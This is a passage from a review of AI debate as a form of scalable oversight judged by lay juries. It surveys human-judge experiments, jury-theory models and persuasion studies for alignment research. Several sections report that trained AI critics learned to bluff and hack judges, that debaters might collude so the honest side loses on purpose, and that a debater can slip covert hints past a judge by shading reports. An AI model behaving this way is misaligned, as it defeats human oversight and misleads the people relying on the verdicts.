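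Suppose the transcript of an AI debate points an ideal reader to the right answer 80% of the time, and each juror agrees with the ideal reader 70% of the time. A juror can be right by reading a sound transcript correctly (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or by misreading a misleading one (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), so each juror's accuracy is 62%. A majority of 11 agrees with the ideal reader 92.2% of the time, so by the same calculation it is right 75% of the time. No panel can do better than 80%. A convener who put 62% into the binomial formula would expect 80% from 11 jurors and near certainty from a few hundred.

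This limit applies even to unanimous verdicts. If both answers seemed equally likely at the start, a unanimous verdict in this example justifies about 80% confidence, whether it comes from 11 jurors or ten million. Dietrich and List conclude that some cases can never meet a demanding standard of proof. If the standard were 95% confidence, no vote on this transcript could meet it.

The model also separates two reasons why jurors might be below chance. They may misread sound transcripts, in which case better instructions could help, or they may correctly read misleading transcripts, in which case better reading lowers their accuracy. For example, if transcripts point to the right answer only 40% of the time, jurors who agree with the ideal reader 70% of the time are right in 46% of cases. Raising their agreement to 90% lowers their accuracy to 42%. The convener would need better debates to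 fix this.

For AI debates, Dietrich and List's least plausible assumption is that jurors beat chance at interpreting every possible body of evidence. A debater on the false side tries to produce a transcript that would mislead most jurors but not an ideal reader. When that succeeds, a large panel reaches the wrong answer even though the evidence was sound. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the share of transcripts that lead most jurors to the right answer, which may be well below the share that would lead an ideal reader to it.

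Dietrich and List contrast shared evidence with a case in which every juror gets a separate, independent item of evidence. A convener could approximate this by running the debate several times and giving each juror a different transcript. Suppose that half the possible transcripts on a question leave jurors 80% accurate and half leave them 40% accurate. Eleven jurors reach a correct majority 62% of the time if they share one transcript and 75% of the time if each reads a different one. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the same two AI systems are likely to repeat their arguments across runs.

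Separate transcripts make the majority less likely to be right than a shared one would if the jurors' average accuracy is below one half. If one kind of transcript leaves jurors 60% accurate and the other leaves them 20% accurate, a majority of 11 jurors is right 38% of the time when they share a transcript, but only 25% of the time when they have different ones. Sharing helps because it gives the whole panel an even chance of getting the kind that leaves jurors 60% accurate.

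### Correlated votes when accuracy is below one half

Votes are positively correlated when one juror being right makes another more likely to be right. This usually counts as a defect, but when jurors' accuracy is below one half, it limits how much adding jurors lowers the majority's accuracy.

*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) gives a formula for equally accurate jurors when every pair has the same correlation, *c*. The formula adds ½(n − 1) × c × (½ − p) × the slope of the binomial curve at *p* to the binomial result. The paper considers only jurors whose accuracy is above one half, for whom the added term is negative and correlation makes the panel less reliable. Below one half, the term is positive and correlation makes the panel more reliable. With 11 jurors at 71%, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the chance of a correct majority from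 93% to 82%. At 29%, it raises the chance from 7% to 18%, still below a single juror's 29%.

An opinion leader can make the votes much more strongly correlated. In a model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each juror copies the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently. If jurors judging independently are right with probability p = 71%, a very large panel corrects a mistaken leader when the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), or about 30%. Above that, the panel adopts the leader's verdict.

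The threshold is the same for jurors who are right 29% of the time, but the consequences are reversed. If they copy the leader less than 30% of the time, a very large panel is almost always wrong, even when the leader is right. If they copy more often, the panel is right as often as the leader, so the convener could have asked the leader alone. A leader no better than the other jurors would bring the panel up to 29%, and one who is right 80% of the time would bring it up to 80%.

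Jurors' verdicts can be correlated across a set of questions even when the jurors don't influence each other. If two jurors judge the four detective stories independently, their verdicts will have a correlation of about 0.11, because both tend to be right on the easiest story and wrong on the most misleading one. On any single story the correlation is zero. A convener who finds correlated votes in a batch of practice debates should check the accuracy on each question before concluding that the jurors copied one another.

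## What experiments with human judges have measured

A convener needs a figure for the jurors' accuracy to apply the binomial formula. Since 2022, researchers have run several experiments in which people without expertise judge debates on questions with known answers. Average accuracy after a debate ranges from just over 50% to 88%. The most accurate judges had practised for weeks and could rely on verified quotations from a text that settled the question. The least accurate were online participants who judged a single debate.

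### Questions about a story the judge has not read

Most of the early experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read a story in full, while the judge saw little or none of it and had to rely on what the debaters said. This imitates a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. The stories were fiction, so judges couldn't answer from general knowledge.

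Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two such studies in 2022, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People wrote the arguments for both sides, and judges had 90 seconds to skim the passage. According to Michael and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

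In their own 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. Each debate set the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine.

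Judges started out nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. By the end, they favoured the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. If the judgments are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 78–90% for debate and 65–83% for consultancy. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

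The participants also judged GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as both a debater and a consultant. They were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was a poor advocate, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its false claims were easy to expose. By comparison, human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

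The researchers then read the human debates that judges had got wrong. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 46%, the honest debater had left out important evidence. A majority vote can make up for inattentive jurors, but not for evidence left out of the debate.

AI debaters did better a year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides over three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. A program checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only those that matched. The researchers recruited and trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with the other judges and the quality of their explanations.

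In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right after 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. About half of the verdicts followed debates, so the margin of error on the 88% would be about three percentage points if the verdicts were independent. The real margin is wider because all the verdicts concern the same 47 questions.

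Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why debate had helped their judges but not the judges in 2022. Their judges could not see the passage, could question the debaters, and could continue the debate until they were satisfied. Khan and colleagues later found that letting human judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy, and that AI judges did no better with more rounds. The hidden passage is therefore the most likely explanation. Judges who can't skim the text for evidence themselves depend on the debaters for all of it.

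The mistakes in consultancies fit this explanation. In 74% of the consultancies that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Much of an opponent's value in these experiments may come from quoting passages that a lone adviser would leave out. Quoting them helps less when jurors already have the evidence but find it hard to interpret.

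### More persuasive debaters

Training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, so it matters whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters become more persuasive. To make a model more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several versions of each argument, often 16, and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince the judge. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength, with an AI model as judge.

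Models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. When copies of the same model debated each other, the AI judge was more accurate with persuasive debaters than with weak ones. In consultancy, however, models selected for persuasiveness improved most at defending wrong answers, and the judge became less accurate.

There is less evidence from human judges, but it supports the same conclusion. Across several experiments in which GPT-4 models debated, people were right after 86% to 92% of the debates in which they could not ask questions. They were less accurate when two less persuasive models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, debated.

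In these accuracy measurements, the two debaters were always equally skilled, so the results don't cover cases where the debater defending the wrong answer argues better. The results also depend on quotations. A story usually contains more support for the right answer, and a skilled debater can find that support and quote it to prove that it is there. When the researchers removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate, because the debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Human judges probably depend on quotations too, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on them.

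### Claims on which judges already had opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

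The researchers recruited 650 people online and selected 34 with mainstream scientific views about the pandemic and 34 with sceptical views. Participants judged a claim true or false, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then judged the claim again. They could ask questions in both formats. The AI model GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and had reference sources to cite. After discarding low-quality work, the researchers were left with 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

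| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The 95% interval around the overall figure of 70.1% is roughly 66–74%, or somewhat wider after accounting for each person judging several claims. Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges benefited most, by 15.2 points, but that figure compares debate with consultancy, and about half of it arises because consultancy made those judges less accurate. Debate itself helped them no more than it helped the sceptics.

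Sceptics were also right almost as often as mainstream judges before any debate. Many of the claims probably concern details that a general attitude to the pandemic does not settle. A convener therefore can't use jurors' broad views on the subject to predict how well they will judge a specific claim.

Judges were often overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is zero for a judge who is always certain and right, and 0.25 for a judge who reports 50% every time. Participants scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than if they had always reported 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is clearly worse.

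### The experiments side by side

Two studies from October 2026 also used human judges. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known technologies, and Liu and colleagues used detective stories. The table below gives the percentage of correct verdicts in each experiment. "Alone" means that judges gave their verdicts before any debate or consultancy, or without one.

| Experiment | Judges | Debaters | Verdicts | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
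|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two studies (2022) | People with 90 seconds to skim the text | People | – | – | – | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | 19 students and researchers | People | 250 | About 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | The same group | GPT-4 | 163 | About 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | 21 trained judges | GPT-4-Turbo | 953 | 60 | 78 | 88 |
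| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | 68 online participants | GPT-4o | 896 | 61–63 | 60 | 70 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Online participants | Claude Opus 4.5 | 507 in five experiments | 41 (debate group), 51 (consultancy group) | 49 | 58 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Online participants | AI models | 369 | – | – | 63 if the true side spoke first, 41 if it spoke second |

Accuracy is highest for trained judges with verified quotations and lowest for untrained online participants without them. The experiments differ in their judges, questions and debaters, so the table can't show how much each affected accuracy.

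### How far the averages apply to lay jurors

Michael and colleagues called their judges non-experts because the judges had not read the story, but many were experienced debaters. Judges learned the correct answer after every debate, and the group held regular sessions to discuss what had gone wrong. Even so, they differed widely in skill. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half of the group was right at least 90% of the time. The average was 84%, so some of the others did considerably worse. A convener who draws jurors at random from the public should expect more people like the weaker judges, and perhaps some even weaker ones.

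Khan and colleagues selected judges who agreed with the others, without looking at the correct answers, so a convener could use the same method on questions nobody can yet check. The method works well when most people are right, but on a subject that misleads most people, it would favour those who share the common mistake.

The choice of questions also matters. Every careful reader had agreed on the answer to each QuALITY question, so anyone with time to read the text could settle it. Many real disputes cannot be settled this way. Two honest experts may read the same studies of a drug's long-term effects and disagree, and a juror who checks that a quotation is genuine still has to decide how much it proves. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions, or on questions that draw on a large body of scientific knowledge.

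The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is closer to a lay jury because they chose participants for their beliefs rather than their skill. For comparable factual claims with citable sources, 70% is a more realistic starting estimate than 84% or 88%. It still doesn't account for newer debaters, since the experiments from 2023 to 2025 used GPT-4 models, which later systems have far surpassed. Better debaters may find stronger evidence for the true side, as they did in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, or they may make a false case harder to detect.

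### Results below one half

Every overall average after a debate in the table is at least 50%, but several groups within these experiments scored lower. Accuracy fell most when a consultant defended the wrong answer unopposed, as happened in 230 of the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues. Judges in these sessions were right 61% of the time beforehand and 37% afterwards. Mainstream judges fell from 64% to 29%, and sceptics from 58% to 47%. The researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so the consultant's arguments probably caused the fall.

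A fall of this size shows that lay people who are usually right can become usually wrong after three rounds of argument. In the debates, having an opponent prevented this on average. But if the honest side argues very badly, a debate may come close to a consultancy with a wrong consultant, so a convener should not assume that having an opponent is enough.

Some groups of judges were also right less than half the time after a debate. Judges who began with the wrong verdict on a COVID-19 claim changed to the right one in 45% of about 165 debates, and those who began at least 70% confident in the wrong verdict did so in 33%. Judges who began with the right verdict kept it in 85% of debates. The judges who began wrong had zero accuracy before the debate, so 45% is a large improvement, but it would not be enough to produce a reliable majority on a claim that nearly every juror gets wrong at first.

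Jurors in the study by Liu and colleagues were also right less than half the time (41%) when the true side spoke second. By contrast, judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right 60% of the time even in their hardest condition, when a human consultant defended the wrong answer.

Each of these groups covers more than one question. As in the example of the four detective stories, average accuracy can be above one half even when a group includes a question that a large panel would almost always get wrong.

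Most of the experiments ran too few debates per question to show whether they included questions that judges get wrong more often than right. Michael and colleagues averaged about one and a half human debates per question, and Rahman and colleagues ran fewer than four per claim. Michael's group checked whether the choice of question explained much of the variation in verdicts and found no clear sign that it did. But with so few debates on each question, they could easily have missed a handful of misleading questions.

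Khan and colleagues collected about ten verdicts per question after debates. When they pooled several judges' verdicts on each question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so the pooled verdict was wrong on only one or two of the 47 questions. Misleading questions therefore seem to be rare when careful readers agree on the answer and debaters can prove what the text says.

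A panel may gain less from pooling than these judges did, because jurors who share one transcript can correct each other's lapses but not poor arguments by the honest debater. Khan and colleagues could not tell which of these two problems pooling mainly corrected.

### Judges that are AI models

Researchers often use weaker AI models as judges because they are cheaper than people and can judge thousands of debates. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used them in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the experiments with a hidden story.

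*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

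A juror who can't read computer code has no way to make such checks, so AI judges' results on these tasks do not show whether lay people would succeed. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people judged 88% of debates correctly and the best AI judge 76%. The AI judges were also overconfident, while people were slightly underconfident. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 differed widely in how well they persuaded AI judges, but people judged debates between copies of either model about equally well.

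An AI judge can be as accurate as human judges on average and still make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that after debates on the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the human judges 70.1%, but the two gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. When the researchers gave the AI judge the participants' ages, politics and beliefs about the pandemic, its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, but it did not agree more often with the people it was imitating. Testing a debate on AI judges may therefore show roughly how often people would be wrong, but not which questions would mislead them.

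## When the false side argues better

In most experiments so far, a single AI model argued both sides, so the debaters should have been equally skilled. A convener can't count on equal skill in a real dispute. If the false side is the better debater, jurors who would otherwise be right 70% of the time may be right less than half the time.

### A model of truth and skill

A simple model shows how large the false side's lead would have to be. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct vote divided by the chance of a wrong one. Log-odds are zero when jurors are 50% accurate, positive when they do better and negative when they do worse. The model adds two terms:

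log-odds of a correct vote = advantage of truth + true side's lead in persuasive skill

The advantage of truth is how much easier the correct answer is to defend when the debaters are equally skilled. If jurors are 70% accurate in such debates, the advantage in log-odds is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The second term, the difference in skill, is negative when the false side is more skilled, and accuracy falls to 50% when it reaches −0.85.

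A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so each point adds ln(10)/400, or 0.00576, to the log-odds. A lead of 0.847 in log-odds therefore equals 0.847/0.00576, or 147 Elo points. A debater with that lead would win 70% of debates against the same opponent if arguing the true side gave neither of them an advantage.

The table starts from jurors who are 70% accurate when the debaters are equal.

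| False side's lead (Elo points) | Accuracy of each juror (%) | Correct majorities among 11 jurors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 92 |
| 100 | 57 | 68 |
| 147 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 42 | 30 |
| 300 | 29 | 7 |

The lead the false side needs to bring jurors down to 50% accuracy depends heavily on how accurate they are when the debaters are equally matched. The online participants in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 58% of the time after a debate, so a 56-point lead would be enough. The trained judges of Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time, so the false side would need a 346-point lead. A 147-point lead would reduce accuracy to 37% in the first group and 76% in the second.

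Having the debaters swap sides separates the advantage of truth from one debater's lead over the other. Suppose jurors are right 80% of the time when debater A defends the correct answer against debater B, and 55% when B defends it against A. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.20. Their average, 0.79, is the advantage of truth, and it corresponds to 69% accuracy when the debaters are equally skilled. Half their difference, 0.59, is A's lead, or about 103 Elo points.

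The model assumes that skill helps a debater equally whether they defend the truth or attack it. It also describes one question at a time, because the advantage of defending the truth can vary widely between questions.

### How one model can give the false side a lead

Using the same AI model on both sides rules out a difference in general ability, but the false side can still make the stronger case. Models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, so a model that is mistaken about the question will tend to argue better for the wrong answer. The true side may also produce a weak speech by chance, since each speech is one of many the model could have written. Adding more jurors to the panel can't correct for that.

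The debaters' roles can also be unequal. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that learned to win by writing at length. It attacked the answers of a solver, which was the same model in a different role. Whenever the solver's answer was correct, the critic was arguing the false side.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, mention two further possibilities that their experiments left out. Some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true, and advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. If they cooperated, the debater arguing the true side could lose on purpose, and the convener would see a debate between equally able systems with no sign of collusion.

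### Rhetoric in the detective-story debates

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is the most direct test of rhetoric on lay jurors. For each of four stories, an AI model wrote one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical style. The 16 versions covered four styles, with two versions of each style for each side. This made 68 debates across the four stories. The researchers recruited 400 people online and kept 369, dropping 29 who had read implausibly fast and two who could not recall what the story was about. Each person judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they accused the real culprit.

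The styles were anchoring, fallacies, jargon and extra length. In the anchoring style, a debater kept relating everything else back to a fact from its opening speech. The longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may come from the added evidence.

Jurors chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used one of the styles, and 49.7% when its opponent did. The average shift towards the side using a style was half this gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness. None of these was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment was too small to show whether one style works better than another.

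The 72 people who read a plain debate chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Adding rhetoric to the first speaker's case did not visibly raise that rate, and choices appeared to shift only when the second speaker used rhetoric. Because so few people read the plain debate, this pattern may be due to chance.

In the regression, the styles changed the log-odds by 0.366, equivalent to about 64 Elo points. A change of that size would bring jurors' accuracy below 50% only on questions where they are less than 59% accurate when the debaters are equally matched.

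The study's design probably makes the styles look stronger than they would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed an AI model. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. On the other hand, these debaters were not trained to persuade people, and trained debaters might find more effective techniques than the four styles, which were taken from the literature on bias.

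### Accuracy when only the false side used rhetoric

Jurors were right in 190 of the 369 debates, or 51%. This average includes debates in which rhetoric helped the true side, so it understates the danger of rhetoric that helps the false side. Liu and colleagues report two totals from which we can calculate jurors' accuracy when only the false side used a rhetorical style.

Of the 297 people who read a debate with rhetoric in it, 153 voted correctly and 174 voted for the side using the rhetoric. Let *m* be the number of people who read a debate in which the false side used it, and *b* the number of those who voted correctly. The remaining *m* − *b* voted for the false side, and so for the rhetoric. Everyone else read a debate in which the true side used the rhetoric, so a correct vote was also a vote for the rhetoric. There were 153 − *b* such votes. Adding the two groups gives

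174 = (153 − b) + (m − b), and therefore b = (m − 21)/2

The design divided the rhetoric evenly between the sides, so *m* is about 149 and *b* is 64. Jurors were right about 43% of the time (64 of 149) when only the false side used a style, compared with 60% (89 of 148) when only the true side did. The exact split hardly matters, since any *m* between 139 and 159 gives 42% or 43%.

With about 149 people, the 95% confidence interval around 43% is 35% to 51%, so the true figure could be just above one half. The difference between 60% and 43% is better established, because it reflects the same shift that Liu and colleagues found significant.

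In the log-odds model, these two accuracies imply that truth was worth about 11 Elo points on average and rhetoric about 60, so a modest change of style outweighed the advantage of being right. The choice of story mattered far more than rhetoric. Among jurors who explained their votes, the true side had a 164-point advantage on the story with the highest accuracy (72%), while the false side had a 156-point advantage on the story with the lowest (29%).

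### What the jurors noticed

Few jurors recognised the rhetoric. When asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read a debate with rhetoric reported biased debating, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30% correctly named the side that was using a rhetorical style. These jurors voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

However, recognising the rhetoric did not make jurors more accurate. Those who recognised it were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. Distrusting the side that uses jargon makes a juror more likely to be right when that side is wrong and less likely when it is right, and the two cases were equally common here. Warning a panel about rhetoric might help more if only the false side used it, but a convener rarely knows that in advance.

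Confidence and experience didn't reliably indicate who was right either. The 107 people who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. People very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity.

Jurors' explanations show how a false side can win using accurate facts. Liu and colleagues had told both debaters not to invent anything beyond the story. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The true side cited marks in the carpet that one guest's pointed heels could have left, while the false side stressed that another guest, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 jurors who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with four of the 16 who gave other reasons.

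Concentrating on physical evidence may not help every panel. In another story, people who relied on it were right 63% of the time, somewhat less often than those who did not (76%). In the two stories with the lowest accuracy, hardly anyone cited physical evidence, perhaps because the debaters had offered little that was useful.

### Speaking order or harder stories

Jurors were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where 75% of 32 people were right when the true side spoke first, compared with 32% of 40 when it spoke second. Taken at face value, these figures mean that speaking second hurt the true side more than any rhetorical style did.

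However, the true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the gap could come from the speaking order or from the stories themselves. Liu and colleagues treat the order as balanced, which is true of the whole set, but four stories are too few for differences in difficulty to average out.

Votes from a website that publishes the stories give some idea of how difficult they were. Readers there had seen the full text and could mark any suspect as guilty. The researchers had the false side accuse the innocent suspect whom readers suspected most, which gave jurors the most tempting wrong answer. The table counts only guilty votes against the culprit or this innocent suspect.

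| Story | True side spoke | Readers' guilty votes that named the culprit (%) | Jurors who were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 84 | 72 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 53 | 66 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 86 | 51 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 58 | 29 |

Readers found the trophy story the easiest of the four, yet only half the jurors got it right. In both stories where the true side spoke second, jurors did about 30 points worse than readers. In the other two, they did 12 points worse and 13 points better. So the stories' difficulty for readers does not explain the gap. Speaking second may have hurt the true side, or the debates on the two stories where it spoke second may have left out the clues that readers had used. Readers are also an imperfect comparison because they had chosen to solve mysteries for fun.

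Running each story in both orders would settle whether jurors favor the first speaker. Until someone does this, a convener could show each order to half the panel, especially since AI judges have favored the second speaker.

### An AI persuader with no opponent

Skilled persuasion can lower accuracy considerably when there is no opponent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Most of them chatted with a partner who was randomly assigned to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding.

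People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. When a partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human partner and 55.1% with Claude. When the partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. A second experiment replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, another AI model, and used some different questions. DeepSeek's arguments for wrong answers reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

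Claude's help added about 119 Elo points to the right answer and 113 to the wrong one, so the right answer gained only slightly more. DeepSeek's help added 89 points to the right answer and 139 to the wrong one, so the wrong answer gained more.

These experiments had no debates, but the log-odds model can be used to estimate how one might turn out. If the two persuaders' effects added up, Claude on both sides would leave accuracy at 71%, about where it started, while Claude defending the wrong answer against a paid human would lower it to 65%. On a question where people start at 50% accuracy, that second matchup would leave them at 44%. In a real debate, opponents also rebut particular claims, which might help the true side do better than these estimates.

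Average accuracy stayed above one half in all these conditions. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, consultants arguing for the wrong answer reduced accuracy more, by the equivalent of about 170 Elo points. They had three rounds and could cite sources, while Claude wrote about 70 words in a typical quiz chat.

Part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders may have come from sounding certain. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, and people went along more often with persuaders who used them. Claude's success at promoting wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not change significantly. People followed Claude's advice less often after they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, but jurors who judge a single debate have no earlier debates to learn from.

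Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may be more persuasive, but their advantage over people probably depends on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared AI with human persuaders across earlier studies and found that results varied widely and that differences in context largely explained the variation.

### Judges much weaker than both debaters

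A gap in ability between the debaters and the judge has a different effect from a gap between the two debaters. Engels and colleagues studied the first kind of gap with AI judges. Models of varying ability debated questions from four collections over three rounds, and the researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a debater and another as a judge.

On three of the four collections, more capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at getting wrong answers accepted. This fits the log-odds model, in which neither side gains a lead when both improve together, so the false side wins no more often. The experiment does not show what happens when only the false side improves.

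Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well a weak but trusted model could supervise a much stronger one. They allowed for a chain of supervision, in which each model that passes becomes the judge of a more capable one. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first judge in general ability, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time.

If a juror's accuracy with equal debaters were as low as 51.7%, arguing the true side would be worth only about 12 Elo points, and a slightly better speech from the false side would make the juror wrong more often than right. The estimate is an extrapolation from AI models and gives little indication of how far today's systems exceed a lay person's ability to follow them. But it shows why a convener should worry about jurors who can't follow a debate even when the debaters are evenly matched.

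*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar limit with AI judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

### A correct verdict with a misleading transcript

Jurors can also reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this possibility mathematically, without human judges, in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In the debate protocol they study, one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The judge checks the disputed step, but small inaccuracies pass.

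A debater can use this tolerance to hint at an unrelated claim by shading every report slightly in the same direction. One shaded report reveals almost nothing, but the total information revealed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the shading is small enough, the debater is still about as likely to win, and the verdict is still correct. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check several rounds together for a consistent lean, which would limit such hints but not prevent them.

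Choosing among true examples could have a similar effect in ordinary language. Imagine a debate about whether a batch of vaccine was contaminated. The true side argues that it was not, but picks evidence that makes the regulator look consistently careless. The jurors reach the right verdict, then judge a second debate about whether the regulator can be trusted. They still have a false impression of the regulator, which no one has challenged. Scoring only the first verdict would not reveal this problem, so a convener who plans to reuse jurors has reason to ask what else the first debate led them to believe.

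### Training debaters to win

Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to errors that changed the answer, but they rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, and the instruction no longer made a difference.

A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning first and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, a critic that had learned to bluff easily swayed it. Letting the solver reply largely compensated, bringing its accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

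Other researchers have found the same tendency. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems (*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, 2026). The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Instead of training their debaters, Gould, Martin and colleagues had them write several versions of an argument and kept the one a judge liked best (*Debate With Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, 2026). This sometimes favoured arguments that appealed to the judge without being better, but adding rounds of debate reduced the effect.

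The judges in these experiments were all AI models, which may have different weaknesses from people. Still, a convener should not treat a debater's past wins as evidence that it is usually right. The more a debater has practised against judges like the jurors, the more important it is that its opponent has had the same practice.

### When skill on both sides helps the truth

There is also good evidence that improving both debaters makes verdicts more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that the most persuasive models gained more when they defended the right answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about stories, with each side equally likely to be wrong. This made an AI judge more accurate, whereas earlier attempts to train debaters had shown no significant gain.

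Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped once they limited the critic's words. At its best, the solver trained through debate answered 74.7% of new problems correctly, while one trained without a critic answered 72.6%. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. More importantly, the debate-trained solver's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, while the solver without a critic became steadily better at convincing the judge and worse at mathematics.

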